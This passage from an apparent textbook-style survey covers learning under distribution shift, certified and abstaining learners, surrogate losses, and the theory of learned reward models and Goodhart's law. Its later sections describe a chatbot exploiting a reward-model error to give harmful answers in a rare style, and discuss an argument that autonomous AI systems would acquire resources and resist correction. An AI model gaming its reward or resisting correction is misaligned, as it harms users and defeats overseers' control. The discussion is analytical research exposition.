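This gives g = 0.92. Her rule is right about good mangoes that are soft and bad mangoes that are hard, so its accuracy is 0.92 × 75% + 0.08 × 87.5% = 76%.

| This season | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mangoes that are soft | 70% | 70% |
| Soft mangoes that are good | 90% | 99% |
| Hard mangoes that are good | 30% | 77% |
| Accuracy of her rule | 84% | 76% |
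| Accuracy of "every mango is good" | 72% | 92% |

However many mangoes she squeezes, she can't learn which column describes the new season, because the share of soft ones is the same in both. Yet her best choice is to keep her rule under covariate shift and to treat every mango as good under label shift.

A few well-chosen labels would help a great deal. The columns differ most on hard mangoes, so she could taste ten of those and, if at least six are good, conclude that the harvest was better. If one of the two columns is right, she would pick the wrong one at most about 6% of the time.

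### When unlabelled data determine the accuracy

Suppose we know the old distribution completely and know exactly how common each input is in the new data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that we can then determine any given classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if these facts, together with our assumptions about the shift, leave only one possible relation between inputs and outputs in the new data.

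If only one relation is possible, she can compute the accuracy from it. Suppose instead that two relations, A and B, are possible and differ on some inputs in the new data. Take a classifier that predicts, at each of those inputs, whichever label is less probable under A than under B. Its error on those inputs is higher under A, and so is its overall error. But everything she knows is the same in both cases, so no method can give her the right accuracy in both. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best predictor.

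Both assumptions in the mango example satisfy the condition. Under covariate shift, she can reweight her old mistakes by how much more or less common each input has become. Soft mangoes are now 1.4 times as common as before, and hard ones 0.6 times as common. Her mistakes last season were soft bad mangoes, which made up 5% of the fruit, and hard good ones, which made up 15%, so the new error rate is 1.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 16%. Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead. Reweighting by input also requires the old data to include every kind of input that appears in the new data. If the stall starts selling a purple variety, she has no old mistakes on that variety to reweight.

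Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, at most 75% of the mangoes could be soft, even if every mango were good, so a stall with 80% soft mangoes would refute label shift. No share of soft mangoes would refute covariate shift.

Garg and colleagues also offer a practical estimate. A developer sets a threshold on the model's confidence so that, on held-out old data, the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate. She then estimates the new error rate as the share of new inputs below the same threshold. For natural changes to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the new photographs showed subtypes of objects that were absent from training, it was off by an average of 18 points on one set of categories, though the other methods they tried did worse there. As the proposition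 implies, the method must fail for some shifts, and a developer without new labels can't be sure hers isn't one of them.

### An error bound with an unobservable term

Theorists have long tried to bound the new error instead of computing it exactly. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states a standard bound for a hypothesis h and a hypothesis class:

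new error of h ≤ old error of h + discrepancy + λ

The *discrepancy* is the largest increase, from old inputs to new ones, in how often h disagrees with some hypothesis in the class. Estimating it requires no labels. The term λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. It is small if one hypothesis works well under both conditions, but estimating it generally requires labels for the new inputs.

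The shopper's class contains four rules, since "soft" and "hard" can each mean good or not good. Her own rule has an old error of 0.20. It disagrees with the rule "no mango is good" only on soft mangoes, whose share rose from 0.5 to 0.7, so the discrepancy is 0.20. Her rule has the lowest sum of old and new errors of the four, so λ is 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36 under covariate shift and 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44 under label shift. The bound is therefore 0.76 under covariate shift, where the actual error is 0.16, and 0.84 under label shift, where it is 0.24.

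Stavropoulos tightens the bound by replacing its first two terms with one quantity, the *shift multiaccuracy error*. For each hypothesis f in the class, take how often h and f disagree on new inputs and subtract f's old error. The shift multiaccuracy error is the largest of these differences. The proof is short. Let f be the hypothesis that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong about a new input, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too, so

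new error of h ≤ (new disagreement of h and f) + (new error of f)

The disagreement is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus f's old error, and f's old and new errors add up to λ. For the shopper's rule the new quantity is 0.20, which lowers the bound to 0.56 or 0.64. Both bounds are still useless to her, mainly because softness is a noisy predictor of taste and λ includes that noise twice. She can estimate the 0.20, which is the same under both kinds of shift, but she is missing λ, which accounts for the entire difference between the two bounds.

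### Learners that may reject the new data

Stronger guarantees are possible if λ is zero. Suppose that a mango's colour and softness determine whether it is good, and that the boundary between good and bad is a straight line that is the same this season as last. Many lines fit the 200 labelled mangoes, but they disagree only about a narrow band of the square. The true boundary is one of these lines, so if the shopper uses any of the others, she can only be wrong about mangoes in the band.

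She can then check the new stall without tasting anything. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen new mangoes falls in the band, the rule for tests without failures lets her be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the stall's mangoes do, and therefore that her error there is at most 0.1%. This holds however different the stall's mix of mangoes is from last season's. If many mangoes fall in the band, she can decline to make any claim.

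Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turn this idea into a general model, usually called TDS learning. The learner receives labelled old examples and unlabelled new inputs. It either rejects the new data or accepts them and returns a hypothesis, and it has to meet two conditions with high probability:

- **Soundness.** If it accepts, the hypothesis has an error of at most ε on the new distribution.
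- **Completeness.** If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. The definition still allows a learner to reject harmless changes. Later work studies "tolerant" learners, which must also accept when the two distributions are close.

Testing whether the distribution of inputs has changed at all is infeasible when inputs have many features, as they usually do. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, note that testing whether n yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed takes about 2^(n/2) samples, which for 100 features is about a quadrillion. Testing only for differences that some function in a limited class can detect takes far fewer samples, roughly the VC dimension of the class divided by ε².

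Klivans and colleagues exploit this with *moments*, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of x₁² or x₁x₂. Their main method has two steps:

1. Compute the moments of the new inputs up to some degree, and reject if any of them differs much from its value under the old distribution.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial to the labelled examples and use its sign as the prediction.

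The method works for classes in which every possible target lies everywhere between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average under the old distribution. The squared gap between them is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If the old and new moments match, the gap is also small on average on the new inputs, so the target cannot be far from either polynomial there.

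Such guarantees require assumptions about the target class and usually about the old inputs, although the new inputs can have any distribution. Klivans and colleagues report these running times, where d is the number of features:

| Target function | Old inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear separator through the origin | Gaussian and similar distributions | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Decision tree of size s | uniform yes-or-no features | about d^(log(s/ε)) |
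| Convex region | Gaussian | at least exponential in d |

Without shift, learning convex regions in d dimensions takes time that grows roughly like 2^(√d), and certifying the result under shift can take far longer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, greatly reduce the time needed for certification when the target depends on only a few directions in the input space and has a smooth boundary. For targets built from k linear separators, their bound on the degree of the sandwiching polynomials grows roughly like k⁵, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially in k.

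If the labels are noisy or the target changes, the error guarantee includes a multiple of λ, and the 2023 paper proves that no learner in this model can avoid some dependence on λ. A learner may therefore accept new data whose inputs look familiar even though the correct outputs have changed.

Certifying a low error can take more data than achieving it, even when nothing has shifted. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) describes a class in which all but √n of n possible inputs have the same label. With a million equally common inputs, at most 1,000 are exceptions. A learner that sees a single labelled example and predicts its label everywhere has an expected error of at most about 0.2%. But if one of the exceptions made up half of the data, the same learner would do very badly. Certifying the low error therefore requires checking that the inputs are about equally common, which takes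 on the order of 1,000 unlabelled examples.

### Abstaining on single inputs

When some of a stall's mangoes fall in the band, the shopper can decline to judge those and label the others, instead of rejecting the whole stall. If her assumptions about the line hold, she is right about every mango she labels.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a general version in 2020, called PQ learning after the old distribution P and the new distribution Q. The learner returns a hypothesis and a *selector*, which decides whether to answer. The probability of a wrong answer on a new input and the probability that the selector rejects an old input must both be small. An abstention does not count as a wrong answer, so the definition can hold even if the selector rejects all the new data. A low error is therefore useful only if the selector accepts a reasonable share of the new inputs, a share the developer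 can measure without labels.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the old inputs, rejecting whole data sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs. A learner that rejects a data set has detected some difference between old and new inputs. The proof applies this learner repeatedly to parts of the input space to separate regions where it accepts from regions that contain almost only new inputs. The selector, which rejects single inputs, then rejects those in the latter regions. Therefore, even for linear separators, certified learning without assumptions about the old inputs is as hard as some problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For linear separators, this difficulty disappears if the learner can obtain labels for inputs it chooses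 before it receives the new data.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster PQ learner for several classes. One is the class of DNF formulas, which are rules such as "(fever and cough) or (fever and rash)". For a formula with s clauses over d uniformly distributed features, the running time falls from about d^(√s) to about d^(log² s). The algorithm repeatedly finds a region that contains disproportionately many new inputs and rejects everything in it.

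Their guarantee also shows how quickly noise weakens such results. Let η be the share of old inputs that the selector may reject. The probability of a wrong answer on a new input is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + lowest old error in the class)/η + ε

where λ_train and λ_test are the old and new errors of the hypothesis that achieves λ. If that hypothesis and the best one on the old data both have an old error of 1%, and η is 10%, the middle term alone is 20%. Part of this weakness is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues found simple cases in which every PQ learner has either an error or a rejection rate on the order of √λ_train, which here would be about 10%.

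A learner that makes predictions one after another, while an adversary inserts some of the inputs, has to trade off wrong answers against needless abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that over T rounds, for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces on the order of either T^α wrong answers or T^(1−α) needless abstentions. With a million rounds and α = 1/2, that is 1,000 of one or the other, up to a constant factor. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to systems that imitate an expert's sequence of actions. Instead of abstaining, these systems stop acting once the situation no longer resembles the demonstrations.

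### Models that change the data they meet

In many uses, unlike the cases so far, the new distribution depends on the hypothesis. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for settings where deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict.

Suppose that trips along a road have always taken 30 minutes, and a navigation app starts to display that figure as its forecast. Drivers avoid roads with long forecasts, so when the app displays f minutes, the trip takes 40 − 0.5f minutes. The forecast of 30 fitted the past perfectly, but the first trips after launch take 25 minutes. If the company retrains the model on those trips, the forecast falls to 25 and trips then take 27.5 minutes. Further retraining brings the forecast to about 26.7, where it matches the trip times that result from displaying it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively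 stable*.

Retraining does not always lead there. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that the trip took 60 − 1.2f minutes, the forecasts would go from 30 to 24, then to 31.2 and 22.6, swinging more widely each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the distribution reacts weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how smooth and how strongly curved the loss is. In the road example, the condition is that a one-minute change in the forecast changes the trip by less than one minute.

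A held-out test set cannot reveal the reaction, because all its examples date from before deployment. Unlabelled new inputs do not exist yet either, so the tests in the previous two sections have nothing to work on. The company needs evidence about how drivers respond, perhaps from displaying different forecasts on randomly chosen days. (Training a model against a learned reward creates a related problem, because the training changes which outputs the reward model has to score.)

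A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers it expects to default, and the higher payments push some of them into default. The bank's records might then match either a low or a high forecast for the same borrower, depending on which one it used, although the borrower and probably the bank would prefer the low one.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification, which Intel adopted for its division circuits, requires no assumptions about how common each input is. For a neural network, someone specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a program tries to prove that the network meets the condition for every input in the set. Such a proof still holds if the input distribution shifts, as long as the inputs stay within the set.

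In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. One property was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

The networks consisted of *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we know which units have positive inputs, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But n units allow up to 2^n combinations of positive and negative inputs. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* that any *complete* verifier, meaning one that always determines whether the condition holds, takes exponential time on some networks. Faster verifiers compute an upper limit on how badly the network could violate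 the condition. They are *sound*, meaning that the condition holds whenever this limit is zero or less. If the limit is positive, the condition may or may not hold.

In a tiny network, for example, two units both receive an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's, which is always 0. A crude verifier that tracks only the range of each unit has both between 0 and 1, so it can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1. It cannot prove the true claim that the output is below 0.5. A better method would take into account that the units are always equal, but the same kind of looseness builds up in large networks.

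Failed attacks on a network do not prove that it is robust. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that people sometimes infer robustness when a search finds no input that breaks the network, even though the search may have missed one.

As with the mango line, a complete proof establishes only the condition that was written down. A popular condition is that a network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of some photograph. If the network mistakes a photographed cat for a dog, the proof shows that it makes the same mistake on all the nearby images. Nobody can state exactly which arrays of pixels show a cat. The aircraft property was useful because engineers could state a necessary condition for good advice without stating everything that makes advice good.

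### Checking answers one at a time

Some tasks don't require a guarantee about the whole function, because people can check each answer when it arrives. If a system factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, a short multiplication shows whether the answer is correct, regardless of how the system found the factors, what data it trained on or how often it has been wrong.

Formal proofs work in the same way. A mathematician states a theorem in a language such as Lean, a model proposes a proof, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem holds. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, produced checked proofs for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

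This guarantee depends on the checking program being correct and the theorem being stated correctly. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and if they had mistranslated one, the checker could have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In software, tests often take the place of a full specification, so a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

Checking a proof exposes errors but does not make a system likely to find a correct one. Predicting how often it will succeed next year still requires estimating its true risk, which is difficult under distribution shift. But users can tolerate a high failure rate if they recognize each failure at once and lose only time. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis has no comparable check, because the right answer may emerge months later, after treatment has started, or may never emerge.

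### Whether open environments have a target to learn

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human intelligence and the environments it operates in have no stable target function to approximate. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Their argument depends on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories. As a non-ergodic example, they use a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting amount. But a player who wins half of the rounds loses about 5% a round on average and ends up with about 0.5% of the starting amount.

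Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic complex systems, so past data never adequately represent the future. If so, a small error on past data does not guarantee a small error on future data. Universal approximation theorems do not provide this guarantee either, because they assume a fixed target function on a closed and bounded region.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantees. If the relation between inputs and outputs can change in any way, Garg and colleagues' proposition rules out certification from old labels and new inputs. But non-ergodicity does not imply that there is no stable target. In Peters's gamble the rule never changes, and anyone who watches a single player for long enough can learn that each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 about equally often. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example does not generalize to real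 complex systems. That may be true, but they still need a separate argument that those systems lack stable rules, and the answer probably differs from task to task. For example, what counts as a tactful reply to a colleague might change over the years, but whether a Lean proof is valid does not.

They also say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, a changing environment does not by itself prevent good responses. The disagreement is over whether any computer program can do what brains do, and the point about distributions does not settle that.

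Landgrebe and Smith concede that the flaws they find in current benchmarks do not prove their thesis. However, they predict that tests with fresh, held-out data will show that machines cannot handle token sequences absent from their training material.

The prediction is false if read literally. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, but training data contain only a few trillion tokens. Most prompts that are not very short are therefore new sequences, and language models answer many of them sensibly.

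The evidence is also against a more charitable reading, that machines will generally fail at new problems. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the competition's graders. Landgrebe and Smith themselves report that leading models solved roughly 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro when it came out. This set of programming problems was designed to limit leaks into training data. Comparable models scored far higher on an older and easier set, but a system that could not handle unfamiliar code would have scored close to zero on SWE-bench Pro.

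As support, they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which the accuracy of "reasoning" models collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Critics replied that some of the test puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers longer than the models could write. The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of novelty, since textbooks and websites have explained its solution for decades.

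Defenders of the thesis could say that Olympiad problems resemble those of earlier years and that programming tasks resemble one another, so neither is novel in the relevant sense. They would be right that such successes don't show that a model will handle the next unfamiliar kind of task. But this defence makes the prediction much harder to test unless Landgrebe and Smith say in advance which tasks are novel enough for a machine's success to count against them.

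## Theory of objective functions: how the quantity optimized stands in for the goal

The guarantees discussed so far concern whichever risk the developer chose to measure. That risk may not reflect what people want from the model, and training usually minimizes a different quantity.

### From a goal to a trained model

Suppose an exporter wants a model that picks mangoes her customers will like enough to order again. Her developers have no formula for that, so they replace it step by step:

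| Step | What they use instead | What the step can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The share of mangoes labelled correctly | Customers may mind a bad mango more than a missing good one, and may not share the taster's opinion |
| 2 | A loss that is easier to minimize | A lower loss can come with more errors |
| 3 | The average loss on 200 tasted mangoes | The sample may be unlucky or out of date |
| 4 | That average plus a penalty on large weights | The penalty may exclude the best boundary |
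| 5 | The weights at which the optimizer stops | Better weights may exist elsewhere |

The sample-size formulas bound the error at step 3. No such bound exists for step 1, because it would require a formula for the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of people who want to identify good scientists. They use scientific impact instead, and then the number of citations, because impact is also hard to measure.

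The errors from each step don't simply add up, because a later step can reduce the error from an earlier one. The penalty in step 4 moves the objective further from the average loss on the sample, but it often lowers the true risk because it stops the learner from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Stopping the optimizer early can have the same effect.

### Surrogate losses

Step 2 is necessary because small changes to a model's weights usually leave its number of errors unchanged, so the error count doesn't show an optimizer which way to go. Developers therefore minimize a *surrogate loss*. The model gives each input a score, and the sign of the score is its prediction. The *margin* is the score multiplied by the right label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the prediction is right. A common surrogate is the *hinge loss*:

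hinge loss = max(0, 1 − margin)

Compare two hypotheses on ten examples:

| Hypothesis | Margins | Average hinge loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 on all ten | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 1 on nine, −4 on one | 0.5 | 1 |

A is always right, but its margin is so small that each answer has a hinge loss of 0.9. B's loss is 5 on its one error and zero on the rest. A learner that minimizes hinge loss therefore picks B. Multiplying all of A's scores by ten would bring its loss down to zero, so this conflict between hinge loss and accuracy arises only if the hypothesis class or the penalty on large weights prevents such scaling.

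In other cases, minimizing the surrogate does minimize the error rate. Take the mangoes with colour 0.6 and softness 0.5, of which 80% are good. If the model gives them a score s between −1 and 1, their expected hinge loss is

0.8(1 − s) + 0.2(1 + s) = 1 − 0.6s

This is lowest at s = 1, which is the right prediction, "good". A negative score would raise the error rate on these mangoes from 0.2 to 0.8 and the hinge loss from 0.4 to more than 1, so the loss would rise by more than the error rate. The same holds for any other probability, and averaging over all inputs gives

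error rate − lowest possible error rate ≤ hinge risk − lowest possible hinge risk

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) relate surrogate risk to the error rate for surrogate losses in general. A surrogate is *calibrated* if driving its risk to the lowest possible value also drives the error rate to its lowest possible value. They prove that a convex surrogate is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable with a negative slope at margin zero, a condition that both the hinge loss and the logistic loss meet.

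"Lowest possible" here means the lowest over all functions, so the score for each input can be set separately. In a restricted class, improving the score for one input can worsen it for another. Suppose there is one feature x and the score is wx, so the learner chooses only the number w. Nine examples have x = 1, one has x = −20, and the right label for all ten is +1. Any positive w gets nine right, but it gives the example at x = −20 a margin of −20w, which raises the average hinge loss above 1. The average is lowest at w = −0.05, where the loss is 0 on that example and 1.05 on each of the other nine, for an average of 0.945. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore produces nine errors when one was achievable, even though the loss is calibrated.

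A different convex loss would not help much. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) studies linear predictors without assuming that the best rule is linear. It finds that the hinge loss gives essentially the best error-rate guarantee of any convex surrogate when some linear predictor gets most examples right by a clear margin.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops bounds that take the hypothesis class into account and apply to learners that only come close to the minimum. With *adversarial* error, a prediction counts as right only if it stays right under every small change to the input. The paper reports that, for most hypothesis classes used in practice, no useful bound of this kind exists for convex surrogates that take the worst loss over those changes.

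Certain conditions on the data can also ensure that minimizing a surrogate gives low classification error. Talwar (2020) proves in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* that minimizing the hinge loss gives a classifier with negligible error on clean data, even if an adversary has mislabelled a constant fraction of the examples. The proof assumes that a linear separator fits the clean data with a modest margin, that all inputs have the same length, and that each class is spread fairly evenly in all directions. An example twenty times as far out as the others, like the one above, violates these conditions.

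### What cross-entropy rewards in a language model

Developers first train a language model to minimize *cross-entropy*, which is the log loss from the section on compression (log₂(1/p) bits for a token with probability p). The expected loss splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + KL(text‖model)

The model can't change the first part. The second is zero only if its probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

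Suppose that, after the words "The capital of Australia is", 70% of documents continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that assigns these same probabilities has an expected loss of 0.88 bits. A model that assigns 99% to "Canberra" and 1% to "Sydney" has an expected loss of 2.0 bits, although it gives the correct answer a higher probability. The objective rewards predicting what authors write, including their mistakes. If the preceding text shows that the author is a careful geographer, "Canberra" becomes a more frequent continuation, and the best prediction gives it a higher probability.

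Cross-entropy also gives every token the same weight. If a model assigns the correct digit in a drug dose a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/2, its loss on that token rises by two bits. Averaged over a 1,000-token document, the increase is only 0.002 bits per token, which slightly better predictions of commas could offset. Even a precise estimate of the average loss on a fresh sample therefore doesn't show how often the model gets doses right.

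### Low error in a reward model

To get answers people want, developers usually train the model further. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot's *policy*, its rule for choosing answers, to give answers with a high predicted reward. The reward model is a learned hypothesis, so this objective contains an error even before developers train the chatbot on it.

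Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study how much harm that error can do in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy by its *regret*, which runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They prove two results:

- If the data give every possible action in every situation some positive probability, a low enough expected error of the reward model guarantees low regret.
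- At any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret.

The two are compatible because "low enough" depends on the rarest case in the data. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. A refusal has a true reward of 1 and any harmful answer has a true reward of 0. One style of harmful answer, with a cat emoji in place of every space, makes up one in 10,000 answers in the data. The reward model gives this style a reward of 2 and is right about everything else, so its average error is 2 × 1/10,000 = 0.0002. A chatbot that maximizes predicted reward will give an answer in this style every time, so its regret is 1.

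The reward model can prefer this style to a refusal only if it misjudges the difference in their rewards by at least 1. That mistake adds least to the average error when it falls entirely on the rare style, and even then it adds 0.0001, because the style makes up one in 10,000 answers. If no other answer is rarer, an average error below 0.0001 therefore guarantees a refusal. But if the rarest harmful style makes up one in a billion answers, the error must be below one billionth. The general bound that Fluri and colleagues derive is also proportional to the probability of the rarest case, and they prove that nobody can improve it by more than a factor of √2.

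An ordinary test would probably miss the problem. Only one in 10,000 answers in the data is an emoji answer, so a random sample of 1,000 answers from the same data has about a 90% chance of containing none. Optimization then shifts the distribution until the chatbot gives only emoji answers.

More balanced data may not be enough either. Suppose there are 101 non-overlapping styles of harmful answer. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one style has a share below 1%. So whatever data the developers collect, a reward model with an average error of 1% could still prefer some harmful style to refusing.

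RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist with such penalties, though they may arise only when the data covers the bad policy even more thinly.

These are worst-case results. Lukas Fluri explains in a summary of the paper that a distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model with low error would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce it. He notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. For example, a network that has learned to recognize bomb instructions in 50 styles may well recognize them in a 51st. The theorem shows that low test error is not sufficient evidence of a good policy, but experiments are needed to find out how often RLHF produces a bad one.

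### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

*Goodhart's law* is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn it into a mathematical question. Let G be the goal, M the measure and ξ the error, so that

M = G + ξ

If somebody keeps only the options with the highest M, what happens to G?

The answer depends on how likely very large errors are. Suppose half of all plans are good (G = 1) and half are useless (G = 0), and the error is independent of G. The table gives the share of good plans among those whose measure exceeds a threshold, for three kinds of error with similar spreads:

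| Threshold for M | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and the power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1.)

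With normal errors, an error above 10 is thousands of times rarer than one above 9, so a plan that measures above 10 almost certainly does so partly because it serves the goal. With power-law errors, the probability of an error above 10 is 0.0010, and the probability of one above 9 is 0.0014. A good plan is then only slightly more likely than a useless one to measure above 10, and very strict selection mostly picks plans with large errors.

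El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar pattern for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the expected goal levels off. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to its average without selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) cover more general distributions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the goal has no upper limit and the error is independent of it and has light enough tails, stricter selection raises the expected goal without limit. If the error has much heavier tails than the goal, the expected goal returns to its average without selection, an outcome they call catastrophic.

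El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how strictly to select on a measure. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is too pessimistic as a general guide, because the rule does not apply to normal errors, and when they gave the goal as well as the errors a power-law distribution, selection became counterproductive only around the top one in four million.

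### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is unlikely for a reward model. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If goal and error are jointly normal, selecting for a high threshold m gives an expected goal of about

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M)

The numerator is the covariance of goal and measure. If the two are jointly normal, stricter selection therefore keeps raising the expected goal as long as they were positively correlated before selection. The correlation among the selected options still shrinks toward zero, so a developer who watched only that correlation might stop too early.

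With other kinds of dependence between the goal and the error, selecting for a high measure can lower the expected goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi study another case in which the goal is always positive and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to 0. Selecting options with a measure above 100 gives an expected goal of about 1/10,000 for one power-law error and about 1/1,000,000 for another with lighter tails. The expected goal is lower with lighter tails because a large error is then a stronger sign of a low goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit because the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors.

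One simulation models a recommendation algorithm for a user whose stated tastes drift toward whatever the algorithm has shown. The measure being optimized underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. The result is described as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

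### Whether a penalty on change prevents this

The usual penalty in RLHF is proportional to the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty fails if rewards have heavy tails. Suppose the starting model has a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of producing an answer with a reward above one million, as under the power law in the table. A new policy could produce such an answer once in every 100,000 answers and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least 10 to the average reward but only about 0.0003 to the divergence (in natural-log units). If these rewards come from errors, users are no better off. With exponential tails, the same change would add about 10 to the divergence, so the penalty would discourage it.

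Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. For one, they scored 16,000 sequences generated by a chatbot and found that the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while increasing divergence by more than 13 units. This is evidence of light tails, though they warn that the errors are probably not independent of the goal and that future reward models may differ.

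Light tails don't rule out the emoji problem either. Rewards in that example never exceed 2, so there are no heavy tails, and the damage comes from a single mistake that optimization can find.

### The argument for a principled limit

Maier and colleagues use the results on Goodhart's law to argue for a limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI systems. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training never fully achieves its objective, because some excess error always remains.
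2. The objective never fully captures what developers want, because human preferences are vague and depend on context.
3. The model's behaviour therefore differs from the goal by an error whose tails nobody can determine.
4. Under strong optimization, harm is a plausible default, and nobody can tell in advance where it begins.
5. Systems that act on their own will tend to acquire resources and resist correction, because this helps with almost any objective. Harm would then take the form of losing control of them.
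6. Developers should therefore limit optimization, for example by stopping early or restricting the size of models.

For goals nobody can write down, the third step follows from the first two. The fourth claims more than the theorems prove. Kwa and colleagues' theorem rules out the harmful case if the error is independent of the goal and has light enough tails, and the goal has no upper limit. Maier and colleagues say the error must also have thinner tails than the goal, but the theorem does not require this. Normal errors also did no harm in the table, where the goal could not exceed 1. Not knowing how heavy the error's tails are is a reason for caution, but not evidence that they are heavy.

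The theorems also describe drawing options from a fixed distribution and keeping those with the highest measure. Gradient descent changes one model gradually, and it is not obvious that a longer run resembles stricter selection. If steps 1 to 4 were enough to establish harm, they would also show that a spam filter is harmful, since it has an imperfect objective and errors with unknown tails. The severe conclusion therefore depends mostly on step 5, which is a claim about agents, not about proxies in general.

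In step 6, Maier and colleagues propose stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but a margin is measured from the point where harm begins, and according to step 4 nobody knows where that is. They could reply that developers should not optimize much beyond the level that has already proved safe in use. That rule would be workable, but it relies on observing systems, and those observations might also show that the danger point is far away.

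### A theorem about catastrophic objectives

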